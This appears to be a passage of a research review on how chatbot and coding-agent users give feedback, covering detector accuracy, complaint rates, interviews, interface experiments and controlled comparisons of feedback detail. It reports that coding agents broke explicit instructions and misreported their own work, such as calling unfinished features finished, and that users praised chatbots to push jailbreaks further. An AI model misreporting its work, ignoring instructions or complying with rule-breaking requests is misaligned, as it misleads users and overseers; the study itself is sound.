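Liu and colleagues gave a different model, GPT-4o-mini, new instructions with worked examples. It reached 61% precision and 36% recall when labeling every follow-up message in a conversation. At those rates, for every 100 messages that contain feedback, it correctly flags 36 and wrongly flags 23 others, so its count of 59 would understate the total. The Mixtral detector, by contrast, flagged about a third too many passages.

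The detector's 61% precision is about what picking messages at random would have achieved, because at least 61% of the messages in the test set contained feedback. Liu and colleagues sensibly used their human labels for the turn-by-turn figures, but they relied on the detector for their larger analyses.

GPT-4 did better in *WildFeedback*. Its agreement with human experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. Shi and colleagues report that people agreed with each other about as well, so dissatisfaction seems hard for people to recognize too.

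All these detectors used models that are now at least two years old. Current models would probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so repeating these searches today might give noticeably different totals from the same logs.

### What users complain about and what they praise

Every study of these logs finds more complaints than praise. Only 9 of the 101 pieces of feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found by hand were positive, and their detector found about 15 negative examples for each positive one. In *WildFeedback* the ratio is only about 3.4 to 1, probably because its signs of satisfaction include jokes, personal details and simple acknowledgment as well as thanks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that negative feedback is more common because users may get a better answer by correcting the chatbot but gain nothing by thanking it.

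Refusals can't explain most of the negative feedback in LMSYS and WildChat. Liu and colleagues took samples of 1,000 exchanges from each collection that led to negative feedback, and compared them with samples that led to praise and samples chosen at random. Refusals made up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were not meaningfully more common before complaints than elsewhere.

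Badly written requests don't explain much of the complaining. In LMSYS, the requests that led to complaints scored slightly worse than average on a scale that measures qualities such as specificity, but in WildChat there was no such difference. When Shi and colleagues asked expert annotators to explain their labels, the annotators most often linked dissatisfaction to a need for revision or to factual errors, and less often to style. Most complaints in these logs therefore seem to be about the answers themselves.

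Praise is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues scored requests with Perspective, a tool that estimates how toxic a text is, and found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both collections. In the examples they read, users tended to praise the chatbot for going along with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to ignore its safety rules, and used praise to encourage it to go further.

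Users give this kind of praise to get the next answer, so it may be a poor measure of the last answer's quality. Training a model to repeat every praised answer would also train it to comply with some harmful requests. But most praise may not be like this. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise had the highest average quality of any group, which is consistent with users being pleased by good answers to demanding questions. The difference in toxicity was also small, although it was measured on messages that the detector had selected, and detection errors would probably make a real difference look smaller.

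People may also give more feedback than they used to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 92 pieces of negative feedback in their sample of 223 conversations, or about 41 per 100, compared with 11 in 100 conversations collected in 2019. Users of the older chatbot had reason to complain, since annotators marked 48 errors in those 100 conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that people now expect more and write to chatbots more naturally. The comparison is weak evidence for a trend, because the two collections differ in their users, tasks and annotators.

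### Corrections to coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. Its users have more to correct than a chatbot's users do, and they can often see a failure by running the program. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with such agents, containing more than 229,000 user messages. In the sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, users pushed back in about 46% of their messages and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns.

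"Pushback" here covers corrections, rejections ("undo that") and reports that something doesn't work. The instructions for labelling corrections also include changes of direction, such as "actually, let's do X instead", some of which are new requests rather than corrections. A small language model labelled the messages. On a test of 100 messages, its yes-or-no decision matched the human label 79% of the time, whereas two people agreed on 94% of messages. The true rate could be several points higher or lower than 46%.

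A stricter definition gives a far lower number. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from an earlier version of *SWE-chat*. A model read each whole session and recorded each breakdown between user and agent once, so several complaints about one problem could count as one breakdown. A second pass then removed 46% of the candidate breakdowns because the conversation didn't support them.

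This left 5.1 breakdowns per 100 user messages for people who ran agents from the command line and 13.2 for those who used them in a code editor. About 70% of the command-line sessions came from *SWE-chat*. The two studies report rates of 46% and 5% on overlapping data, but both can be right because one counts every message in which a user pushes back and the other counts separate problems supported by good evidence.

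The type of task predicts how often users push back. Baumann and colleagues sorted requests by topic and found a pushback rate of 74% for work on user interfaces, where users can immediately see errors such as a misplaced button. The rate was equally high for debugging version-control records, but most of those requests came from a single project. Requests to write or change code drew more pushback than requests to explain or test it. Users pushed back at about the same rate whether the agent had written none of the final code or nearly all of it.

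Earlier breakdowns also predict later ones. Tang and colleagues found that when one session on a project had a breakdown, the next session had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. Session length alone seems to explain less. Command-line sessions were longer than editor sessions, with a median of five user messages compared with three, but had fewer breakdowns per message. The two groups also used different agents for different work, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

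Neither study shows whether expertise affects how often users correct the agent. Baumann and colleagues label many users "expert nitpickers" partly because they give precise corrections, so finding that these users correct the agent often would be circular. A proper test would need a separate measure of skill, such as years of experience.

The evidence on change over time is mixed. Baumann and colleagues found that pushback stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The growing number of command-line sessions in the later months may explain part of that fall, since those sessions have fewer breakdowns per message. Over the whole period, the most common problem was that the agent broke an explicit instruction, which happened in 38% of breakdowns. In another 23%, the agent misreported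 its own work, for instance by saying that a feature was finished when it wasn't. Both problems grew as a share of breakdowns over time, while the share involving faulty code fell.

Users of coding agents seldom confirm that a problem is solved, just as chatbot users seldom give praise. Tang and colleagues could tell from the conversation that someone had fixed the problem in only 9% of breakdowns. In the rest, the user may have been satisfied or may have given up. A developer who treats silence after a correction as approval of the new answer will sometimes be wrong, and often won't be able to tell from the conversation alone which cases they misread.

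Users also fix mistakes without reporting them. Tang and colleagues point out that a programmer may quietly repair a small coding error but tends to complain when an agent ignores an instruction. This is the same distortion as in the earlier example about wrong dates and unsuitable tone. In *SWE-chat*, users left almost 30% of the agents' code out of the versions they saved. Some of those deletions probably followed a complaint, but others may have been the only sign that the user disliked the code.

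*SWE-chat* may be missing the worst sessions, because developers join by installing a logging tool and the log becomes public only when they save their work to a shared project. If a user argues with an agent for an hour and then discards the work, none of those corrections reaches the data. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this problem. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of sessions with GitHub's own cloud agent, criticizes *SWE-chat* for favoring successful outcomes and avoids the problem by using logs that GitHub displays for every task in a public project.

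## Interviews and laboratory studies: why users say so little

Conversation logs don't show what users considered writing but decided against. Researchers have to ask people or watch them work to learn why someone who gets a bad answer says nothing, or only "try again". Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about their use of chatbots, built an interface meant to remove the obstacles those people described, and tested it in an experiment with 20 participants.

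### What people do instead of writing a correction

Eleven of the 16 interviewees came from large technology companies or universities and used chatbots for long tasks such as coding, research and writing. The other five, who included schoolteachers and house-helpers, mostly wanted medical help, clothing recommendations or answers to general questions. The most common complaint, from ten people, was that the chatbot lost track of what they were trying to do. Others complained that it invented facts or agreed with them when they were wrong.

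Few participants explained what was wrong with a bad answer. Eight of the experienced users said they usually just repeated or reworded the request, one of them "out of sheer laziness". Six accepted a flawed answer and fixed it by hand, five started a new conversation, and four tried a different chatbot. One person stopped giving feedback once the chatbot had got something basic wrong more than twice, and another gave up on the task if it wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes.

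Most of this would not show up in a log. A user who fixes the text by hand or moves to a competitor would look the same as one who left satisfied. A user who starts a new conversation would too, unless the developer links that person's conversations and notices the repeated request.

The five inexperienced users were especially likely to give up, because they didn't know they could give feedback. Some said ChatGPT had never asked them for any. Microsoft lists this lack of awareness among the common pitfalls of feedback systems, along with users not knowing which item a button refers to or what will happen to their rating.

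One experienced user sometimes held back for a different reason: they were also learning from the chatbot's answers. People who don't know a subject are poorly equipped to correct answers about it, even when the interface makes corrections easy to submit.

### Four barriers to good feedback

Sharma and colleagues sorted these accounts using the philosopher Paul Grice's proposal that people in conversation expect each other to be relevant, truthful, clear and suitably informative. For each expectation, they identified a barrier that combines a failing of the chatbot with a response from the user that makes the problem worse.

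- **Common ground.** The chatbot drifts away from the user's goal, and the user stops trying to bring it back. In the treaty case, the summary might shrink to 100 words when the user complains and then grow back to 300 two messages later. The user opens a new chat, which throws away everything the two had settled.
- **Verifiability.** The chatbot makes unsupported statements, and the user doesn't check them. One interviewee said that out of five papers the chatbot cited, it would make up one or two. Another admitted to looking only at the overall structure of an answer, which would let the date 1658 through.
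- **Communication.** The chatbot apologizes and repeats itself instead of asking what the user means, and the user can't put the problem into words. One person could see that the parts of a chart were in the wrong places but found it hard to describe where they should go.
- **Informativeness.** The chatbot does too little or too much, for instance by changing code that nobody asked it to touch. The user replies with too little for it to go on, such as "that's not right".

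The scheme explains why so many written complaints are vague. The user may be saving effort, may not have the words, or may have learned that detail doesn't help. But the choice of four barriers comes from Grice's list rather than the interviews, and one researcher did most of the coding. The barriers are also based only on the 11 experienced users. They leave out the reason the inexperienced users gave, which is that they had never thought of correcting a chatbot. Such users need to learn that they can do so before any of the four barriers can matter.

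### An interface that draws out more detail

The experimental interface, FeedbackGPT, looked like ChatGPT with seven additions. Users could highlight a passage, mark it as good or bad and attach a comment. They could also open a side panel and answer short questions until a vague complaint became a specific one. The interface also offered advice on a message before the user sent it, reusable instructions, an undo button, a side-by-side view of different versions, and an explanation of how the model had interpreted the feedback. It ran on an unmodified GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

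Each of the 20 participants did two writing tasks, one with ordinary ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT, and spent at least 20 minutes on each. They chose from three topics: a fellowship application, a plan to improve their neighbourhood and a pitch to recruit people for a leadership programme. Sharma and colleagues wanted topics that drew on personal experience, so that the chatbot would lack facts only the user could supply. They then classified every message in which a participant judged, corrected or guided the chatbot after its first answer. A message was "goal-referenced" if the participant mentioned what the text was supposed to achieve, and "actionable" if the participant said what to change.

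| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-referenced feedback messages | 32% | 58% | Yes |
| Actionable feedback messages | 66% | 91% | Yes |
| Clearly worded feedback messages | 78% | 85% | No |
| Characters per feedback message | 242 | 585 | Yes |
| Productivity, rated by the user out of 5 | 3.63 | 3.65 | No |
| Quality of the text, rated by the user out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 | No |

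The ChatGPT column is surprising after the interviews, because even without special help, two thirds of the participants' feedback messages specified what to change and more than three quarters were clear. The score for mentioning the goal was low, but that may matter less than it seems, since a correction like "It was 1648" shows exactly what to fix without mentioning the purpose of the summary. These participants were familiar with chatbots and came from technology companies and universities, so other people's messages may well be vaguer. Still, the result suggests that people who keep working on an answer often give usable feedback, and that the larger loss of feedback comes from those who give up.

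The gain in actionable feedback is the most convincing result. The reported standard errors imply a true average gain of between 16 and 34 percentage points, compared with about 5 to 47 points for goal-referenced feedback. For clarity, the range runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 24. The change in clarity wasn't significant, but with only 20 people that is weak evidence of no change, and clarity may have improved as much as the other two measures.

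The increase in length is harder to interpret. FeedbackGPT added each highlighted passage to the user's message next to the comment about it. Unless the researchers left those passages out of the count, the chatbot wrote some of the extra characters and the user only selected them. Reusable instructions could also lengthen a message without any extra typing. Sharma and colleagues used length to measure whether feedback was "progressive", meaning that people keep giving it as the work develops, but a long message doesn't show that its author will give more feedback later.

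Giving better feedback took more effort. Nine of the 20 participants still felt burdened with finding the right thing to say, and one described a heavier mental load along with a greater sense of control. The extra effort may be why participants rated themselves no more productive. No independent reviewer graded the finished texts, so the experiment shows that the interface changed what people wrote to the chatbot, but not that it improved the resulting texts. Controlled comparisons test more directly whether detailed feedback improves the chatbot's next answer.

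The chatbots also rarely lost track of the user's goal in the experiment, although this was the problem interviewees complained about most. Sharma and colleagues found it in only 1.5% of turns with ChatGPT and 3.5% with FeedbackGPT, while roughly half of all turns with either system contained unsupported statements. The tasks were probably too short for the chatbot to lose track often, so it remains uncertain whether comments and highlights would help in a project that runs for days.

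The experiment also can't show which of the seven additions worked, because participants had them all at once, although in interviews they mostly credited the inline comments and the clarifying questions. Participants had also agreed to spend an hour on the study, while at home they could have closed the window. The results therefore show how an interface can improve feedback from people who are already giving it, but offer little evidence of how many silent users would start.

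Writing about one's own life also suits this kind of interface unusually well. Someone writing a fellowship application knows all the relevant facts and only has to convey them, unlike someone who asks for a summary of an unfamiliar treaty.

### People who teach machines by reward

Long before modern chatbots, researchers noticed that people given a scoring button try to use it for other things. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people train a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie tried actions such as picking up eggs or turning towards the oven. The trainers dragged the mouse up to send a positive score or down to send a negative one, and could click on an object to show that the score applied to it. The researchers told the trainers that they could not give Sophie instructions.

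Fifteen of the 18 trainers gave positive scores to an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf, most likely because they wanted Sophie to pick it up. The scores made no sense as judgments of Sophie's past actions, since an empty bowl on the shelf is no part of making a cake. But the learning program treated every score as feedback on what had just happened, so it counted these instructions as praise. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), a review of research on people who train learning systems, reports that Sophie learned significantly better after the researchers changed the program and the interface to accept such guidance.

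Chatbot users have less need to misuse a button this way, because they can type what they want. Some do something similar when they praise a chatbot to coax it into breaking its rules, since they too want to steer what comes next.

About 70% of the scores Sophie received were positive, and most trainers gave more positive scores than negative ones even in the first quarter of training, when she was still getting most things wrong. In chatbot logs, complaints far outnumber praise. The two findings are compatible if people give whichever feedback they think will be useful. Several of Sophie's trainers believed she would learn better from encouragement, and a negative score produced no visible reaction, so it may have seemed pointless. Chatbot users aren't trying to teach anything, but a complaint may get them a better answer.

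*Power to the People* describes a technical problem that the surplus of praise caused in 2012 work by Knox and Stone, in which people trained a simulated frog to reach water. The exercise ended at the water, so if a trainer rewarded many of the steps along the way, a program that maximized total reward did better by wandering than by arriving. Many of the programs did learn to avoid the water. The trainers' feedback was sensible by human standards, and the fault lay in how the programs added it up.

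Sophie's trainers also adjusted their feedback according to whether it seemed to work. They gave more scores per action as training went on, and in interviews they said they had realized their feedback was helping. Many tried scoring individual objects at first but stopped because it didn't seem to do anything, and the program did in fact ignore which object they clicked. Amershi and colleagues report a similar effect at MovieLens, a film recommendation site. People rated more films when they read on the site how much their ratings would help other users, and even more when the message mentioned users with similar tastes.

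Thumbs buttons do badly by this standard. Clicking one usually changes nothing the user can see, whereas a user who types "It was 1648" gets a new summary within seconds. Microsoft advises designers to acknowledge feedback, explain how they will use it, and say whether the user will notice any immediate change.

People who can choose how to teach a system want to do more than score it. In a 2011 experiment that Amershi and colleagues describe, people could teach a simulated drone by demonstrating a task, giving an example of a concept or giving feedback. None of them taught by feedback alone, and they generally used it after one of the other methods. In another, from 2007, people saw paper mock-ups of an email-sorting program that made mistakes. They could write whatever they liked, and they made about 500 suggestions, including which features of a message the program should look at and how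 much weight to give each.

Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of learning by trial and error, and asked how they would help. The 204 answers included praise and punishment, but also corrective advice, demonstrations and information such as a map of the room. Some people chose to withhold feedback, for example to avoid disturbing a robot that had begun to find the best path, so a teacher's silence can be a deliberate form of approval.

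People would probably say less in practice than this study suggests. Its participants only had to describe their help, not provide it, and people asked how they would help are more likely to offer advice than a grade. The study does show that a good-or-bad signal covers only a small part of what people think of when they picture themselves teaching.

### When a question helps and when it interrupts

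If users stay silent because nobody asked, a developer could ask them, but early experiments with robots showed that a system can ask too many questions. In a 2010 study by Cakmak and colleagues, which Amershi and colleagues summarize, people taught a robot new concepts by example. One version of the robot asked question after question. It learned quickly, but people found the questions annoying, and some said they had lost track of what they were teaching or had begun to "turn their brain off". Versions that asked only some of the time learned just as fast and were more pleasant to teach. People most liked the version that waited until they invited questions.

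Occasional questions seem to do little harm. *When a Voice Assistant Asks for Feedback* (Deng and Murari, 2021) reports an experiment at Amazon with 50,000 voice assistant customers. The assistant followed fewer than 1% of requests from one randomly chosen group with a question such as "Did that answer your question?" and asked the other group no such questions. Over periods of up to eight weeks, the groups used the assistant about equally often, were equally likely to come back the next day and made unprompted complaints at about the same rate.

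However, the questions were so rare that the experiment had little chance of finding harm. Most customers in the first group would have heard few or none, so the group's average would hardly have changed even if every question annoyed the person who heard it. Some customers were clearly annoyed, as the researchers mention replies such as "shut up" and "go away".

Deng and Murari also looked at how the number of questions affected people's willingness to answer. Among the customers who used the assistant least, the share of questions that got a proper answer stopped rising at three questions a week. For moderate users it stopped at four, and for the heaviest users it was still rising at five. These turning points are a rough guide at best, because they come from ordinary usage records, and customers who heard more questions may have differed in other ways from those who heard fewer. People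 were more likely to cut off a question with something like "stop" if it was of a type that fewer people answered.

A 2021 study by Xiao and colleagues, cited by Sharma and colleagues, found that the wording and placement of a question also strongly affect when and how users of a music service's voice assistant are willing to give corrections. Microsoft warns that any request for feedback may be inefficient or even dangerous in some situations, such as driving.

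These findings suggest that the best time to ask for detail is just after a user has shown dissatisfaction. Cakmak's participants preferred questions they had invited, and a user who writes "That's not right" has in effect invited one. Replying "Is it the date, the length or something else?" continues a conversation the user started, and the answer helps with the user's own task. The side panel in FeedbackGPT worked this way, and one participant said that it prompted them for details, which they then supplied.

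That approach can't reach the users who fix the text themselves or leave. To learn about them, a developer has to ask a short question of a random sample of users, including those who seem content. The Amazon experiment suggests that people will tolerate such questions if they are rare. But people in that experiment only had to answer yes or no or give a number, and they might be less patient if asked to explain what was wrong.

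### Whether elicited corrections are as informative

None of these studies compares elicited and volunteered corrections of the same answers, so any judgment has to be indirect. Elicited corrections can probably be as detailed as volunteered ones, and may be more detailed. The side panel's questions got people to mention things they would otherwise have left the chatbot to guess. Such questions most help people who wanted to say something but lacked the words.

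Ready-made choices can also spare users from having to word their feedback themselves. In a 2011 MovieLens experiment, users could respond to a recommended film with a phrase such as "Like this, but less violent". In a user study, 89% of participants liked the feature and 79% wanted the site to keep it. Choosing a phrase takes little more effort than giving a thumbs-down, and the developer also learns in which direction to change the recommendation. This works only for faults the designer thought to list. With a menu of "too long", "too short" and "wrong tone", a user could not report that a treaty's date was wrong.

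Volunteered corrections show what users care about, but this advantage may be lost when the chatbot asks for corrections. A user who takes the trouble to write "I asked for 100 words" evidently cares about the length. If the chatbot asks every user what could be better, some will name a fault to be polite or to get the question over with, and the developer can't easily tell their complaints from serious ones. A direct question about tone would bring out complaints that people seldom volunteer, but it would also make tone look more important to users than it is. Developers should therefore not compare the number of complaints on topics they asked about with the number on topics they didn't.

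Asking users about an answer does not by itself uncover errors they believe, but it can help if the question comes with something to check the answer against. Amershi and colleagues describe two 2010 studies by Rosenthal and Dey in which people labelled emails and recordings of activities for a learning system. Their labels were most accurate when the system showed them enough context and its own guess, but not how uncertain it was about that guess. For the treaty summary, the equivalent would be to show a passage from a reliable source beside the sentence about the date and ask whether the two agree.

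## Controlled comparisons: being told an answer is wrong versus being told why

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* was an early comparison of telling a chatbot that its answer is wrong with telling it why. In this 2022 experiment, people filled in a form after every chatbot answer. The form collected several types of feedback on the same answers, so the researchers could train the same chatbot on each type in turn and compare the results.

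### Several kinds of feedback on the same conversations

The first round of training data covered about 38,500 answers. Paid crowdworkers called just over half of them good. For the rest, they supplied a better search query (13% of all answers), picked out a search result that the chatbot should have used (18%) or wrote a better answer (17%). The researchers used this feedback to train BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, two chatbots that could search the web and were tiny by current standards.

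Each type of feedback needed its own training method:

- **Binary labels** trained a model to predict whether a person would be satisfied. In "reranking", this model picked the best of several drafts. In a method called DIRECTOR, the chatbot itself learned to make such predictions and used them to choose each next word.
- **Free-text comments** became text for the chatbot to reproduce, with a special marker to keep them apart from ordinary answers.
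- **Rewritten answers** became examples for the chatbot to imitate.
- **Corrections to single steps**, such as a better search query, trained the part of the system that had gone wrong.

Crowdworkers then talked to the trained chatbots and judged each answer.

| Training | Good answers, BlenderBot 2 | Good answers, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free-text comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
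| Binary labels, reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Binary labels, DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Rewritten answers | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to single steps | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Single-step corrections and binary labels, DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

On SeeKeR, both ways of using binary labels beat training on rewritten answers, and only corrections to single steps did better than the labels. On BlenderBot 2, however, training on rewritten answers beat using binary labels. The best result for each chatbot came from using labels and corrections together.

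The ranking partly reflects how much feedback of each type there was and how well the training method used it. Every answer had a binary label, but only about one in six had a rewritten version. The free-text method was especially weak because it taught the chatbot to write complaints rather than act on them. The researchers say a better method might get more out of the comments.

Binary labels also did less well on the rating out of 5 that people gave the chatbot at the end of each conversation. Training on binary labels with DIRECTOR barely changed this rating, which went from 3.09 to 3.07 for BlenderBot 2 and from 3.52 to 3.48 for SeeKeR, even though more of the individual answers were good.

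Labutov and colleagues had already made a cleaner comparison with their system for translating questions into database queries. One version ignored what people had written and only ruled out the query they had rejected, as it could have done with just a thumbs-down. Another version also used their words. It translated new questions more accurately, and its lead grew as the researchers added more questions with feedback. Ruling out the rejected query helped only a little, as we would expect from the information argument, because many other queries remained possible.

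### Planted errors and three levels of detail

A current language model can read a complaint and revise its answer at once, so researchers can now compare types of feedback without training anything. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this in 2026 with errors that they had planted themselves:

1. They took 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, along with answers from OpenAI's o3 model.
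2. Google's Gemini 3 Flash spoiled each answer in four different ways, which produced 2,000 faulty answers. It swapped a cause with its effect, deleted an essential detail, replaced a name or number with a wrong one, or reversed a logical condition. In one example, a command that should delete only inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes all of them.
3. The same model wrote a short, casual message about each error at each of the three levels of detail, from the full correction down to a bare "Wrong".
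4. Two models revised the faulty answers with and without a message. The larger was Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller was Qwen3-8B, an open model.
5. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, acted as an LLM judge. It read the most detailed message and decided whether each revision had fixed the error.

| What the message said | Errors fixed, larger model | Errors fixed, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 86.3% | 49.2% |
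| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The paper's body text gives lower figures for the smaller model, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the fix. The figures above are more likely to be right, because they appear in two of the paper's tables and match the average across the four error types.

For both models, saying only that the answer was wrong produced about a third of the gain from the full correction. Naming the problem produced about 70% of the full correction's gain for the larger model but only about half for the smaller one. The larger model could usually fix an error once told what the problem was, while the smaller one more often needed the solution as well.

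The middle rows are less precise than the others because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the two vaguer messages on only 100 requests per error type. An appendix gives a second set of figures for the larger model: 81.7% with no message, 84.9% when the message said only that the answer was wrong, and 90.9% when it named the problem. The order is the same, but naming the problem adds about nine points instead of six or seven. For swapped causes and effects, saying only that the answer was wrong lowered the share of errors fixed from 84.8% to 79.6%, though a difference of about five answers in a hundred may be chance.

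This design probably understates the value of a thumbs-down. Every answer in the experiment was faulty, and even without a message the model had instructions to look for gaps and inaccuracies and revise. A developer with a million unrated answers doesn't know which ones need revising. Much of the value of a thumbs-down comes from identifying them, and in this experiment the model that received no feedback already had that information.

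However, the planted errors make corrections look more effective than they should, because each answer had one known fault and the simulated user always identified it correctly. Human checkers confirmed that 92% of a sample of 64 spoiled answers were wrong. The figure was only 59% for creative writing, so the main results exclude those requests.

The benefit also depends on how well a model can use the feedback. In a smaller test on about 400 faulty answers, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B fixed 48.5% without feedback and 54.7% with it. Its rate without feedback was almost the same as that of the smaller model in the main experiment, but it gained only a fifth as much.

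### Problems with known answers

In this experiment, an LLM judge decided what counted as a fix. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided that by using questions with known answers. A model attempted each question up to ten times. After a wrong attempt, it received either the sentence "The answer is wrong!" or an explanation of the error from a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, which had seen the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution. Software masked the final answer if the explanation revealed it.

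Models scored clearly higher when told why an answer was wrong than when told only that it was wrong. With explanations, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with about 47% without them. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached 96.5% compared with about 86%. The AIME test had only 30 problems, so the gap there amounts to eight problems. Two other Llama models showed gaps of similar size.

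A model that is told only whether each answer is right or wrong should be able to solve a four-option multiple-choice question within four attempts, by elimination. Jiang and colleagues found that models often failed to do this and kept returning to the same one or two options, even when the feedback showed that these were wrong. Models therefore don't use some of the information in a binary rating.

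Jiang and colleagues estimated how well each model would have done if it had made full use of explanatory feedback, and every model fell short of that estimate. On AIME, even the best models were still 15 to 25 points below it after ten attempts. The researchers examined the questions that the strongest model never solved and attributed most of the failures to the model not following clear and accurate feedback. This feedback came from a tutor with the answer key, whereas chatbot users often ask a question because they don't know the answer.

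*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models struggle to find their errors or to repair them. It used 1,000 problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. A model passed only if its answer met every requirement, and it had four chances to revise. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the model learned before revising | Problems passed |
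|---|---|
| First answer, before any revision | 29.5% |
| Nothing | 31.3% |
| The complete checklist | 75.8% |
| Which requirements it had failed | 94.7% |

The model could make most of the repairs but could not tell what needed repairing, which agrees with the result for the larger model in the planted-error experiment. When Lee and colleagues gave models only half of the checklist as feedback, the models fixed the faults on that half and struggled with the others. If a user complains about the date in a treaty summary but not about the summary's length, the revision will probably be just as long.

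Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may find more of their own mistakes. *RefineBench* also scored answers on the same checklist that supplied the feedback, so a model shown its failures was also shown exactly what would raise its score. Using one checklist for both is reasonable when it describes a good answer, but it becomes a serious problem when the checklist is just whatever a user happened to complain about.

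### Which corrections should apply to everyone

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated their experiment with complaints from real conversations, keeping only the 47.9% that a model had classed as general rather than personal. They then had the two models revise 1,000 answers. The larger model addressed the problem in 70% of cases without the user's complaint and 89% with it. The smaller model did so in 26% of cases without the complaint and 53% with it.

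These gains therefore describe the more useful half of real feedback, and a second study suggests that the useful share may be smaller still. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each follow-up message into its separate points and had a model sort them by their relation to the original request:

| Type of point | Share in real conversations | In the treaty exchange |
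|---|---|---|
| Something every valid answer needs | 18–19% | "It was 1648, and I asked for 100 words." |
| An optional refinement | 43–44% | "Explain it with a comparison to a modern treaty." |
| No usable direction for the original answer | About 38% | "Now write me a poem about the sea." |

The shares of 18–19% and 47.9% are compatible because Li and colleagues count points within messages instead of whole messages, and they use a stricter standard. A missing detail that would help most readers can be relevant to everyone even if a valid answer could omit it. Li and colleagues also count length as a requirement if the original request set a limit, while the instructions used by Don-Yehiya and colleagues give "Make it shorter" as an example of personal taste. Depending on the standard, roughly a fifth to a half of real feedback gives a developer a reason to change the answer for everyone.

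Teaching necessary changes and optional refinements separately seems to help. Li and colleagues taught a model to make the necessary changes by default and trained a separate component to decide when an optional refinement was appropriate. When they taught both kinds as default behaviour, the model scored about two points lower on each of three tests.

Their study also gives a reason to be careful with simulated users. They had another model check whether feedback was relevant, specific, actionable and helpful in diagnosing the problem. Feedback met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users but only 50.4% of tasks with real ones. The difference hardly changed when they compared similar tasks. The simulated messages in the planted-error experiment came from a different source and were deliberately short and low-effort, but they too differed from real complaints because they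 were always correct.

### When rewritten answers lost to fresh ones

A year before the planted-error experiment, Liu and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about real feedback. They took 1,000 exchanges from LMSYS and 1,000 from WildChat in which the user had complained, and had GPT-4o-mini produce two new answers to each request. It produced the rewritten answer using the original answer and the user's complaint, and the fresh answer using only the request. A reward model then scored both answers twice, first with only the request as context and then with the complaint included.

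| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint hidden | LMSYS, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer beats the original | 86% | 81% | 90% | 89% |
| Rewritten answer beats the original | 61% | 89% | 46% | 84% |
| Rewritten answer beats the fresh one | 19% | 48% | 9% | 44% |

The rewritten answers lost heavily to the fresh ones when the complaint was hidden, and still didn't win when it was shown. The researchers concluded that feedback from real conversations is a noisy training signal, and they got mixed results when they trained models on the two sets of answers.

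Part of the loss when the complaint is hidden is to be expected. In the vegan pasta example, a scorer who knows only the original request has no reason to prefer the vegan version and may prefer the one with cheese. Liu and colleagues did not remove personal complaints like this one, which make up at least half of the total by the later estimates. A low score for following such complaints is the right result for a developer who wants to improve the answer for everybody, but the score with the complaint shown is a fairer measure of whether the rewritten answer suited the person who complained.

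The two kinds of answer also differed in their starting point, as well as in the feedback. The rewritten answer started from an original LMSYS answer, most of which came from models much weaker than GPT-4o-mini, and may have kept its structure and some of its faults. The fresh answer was written from scratch. In the 2026 experiment, both versions were revisions of the same old answer, so only the feedback differed. Liu and colleagues' comparison is still useful to a developer with access to a stronger model, who may do better to have it answer the question again than to have it repair an old answer.

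### Can LLM judges recognize a fix?

Another explanation, offered by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, is that automatic judges fail to recognize the improvement. To test it, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare revisions made with feedback ("informed") and without it ("uninformed"). The judge saw the request and both revisions but not the complaint. They then repeated the count using only the pairs in which the informed revision had fixed the problem and the uninformed one had not. They argue that a good judge should always prefer the informed revision in those pairs.

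| Errors and reviser | Informed preferred, all pairs | Uninformed preferred, all pairs | Informed preferred when only it fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, larger model | 27.2% | 37.8% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Planted, smaller model | 51.2% | 34.3% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Real, larger model | 32.5% | 55.4% | 34.0% of 215 |
| Real, smaller model | 35.0% | 51.8% | 54.0% of 274 |

The remaining verdicts were ties. In three of the four rows, the judge preferred the uninformed revisions overall, much as Liu and colleagues' scorer had preferred fresh answers. That alone proves nothing, because both revisions often fix the problem and the uninformed one may then be better in other ways. The last column gives the relevant evidence. For real complaints, the judge chose the informed revision only 34% to 54% of the time.

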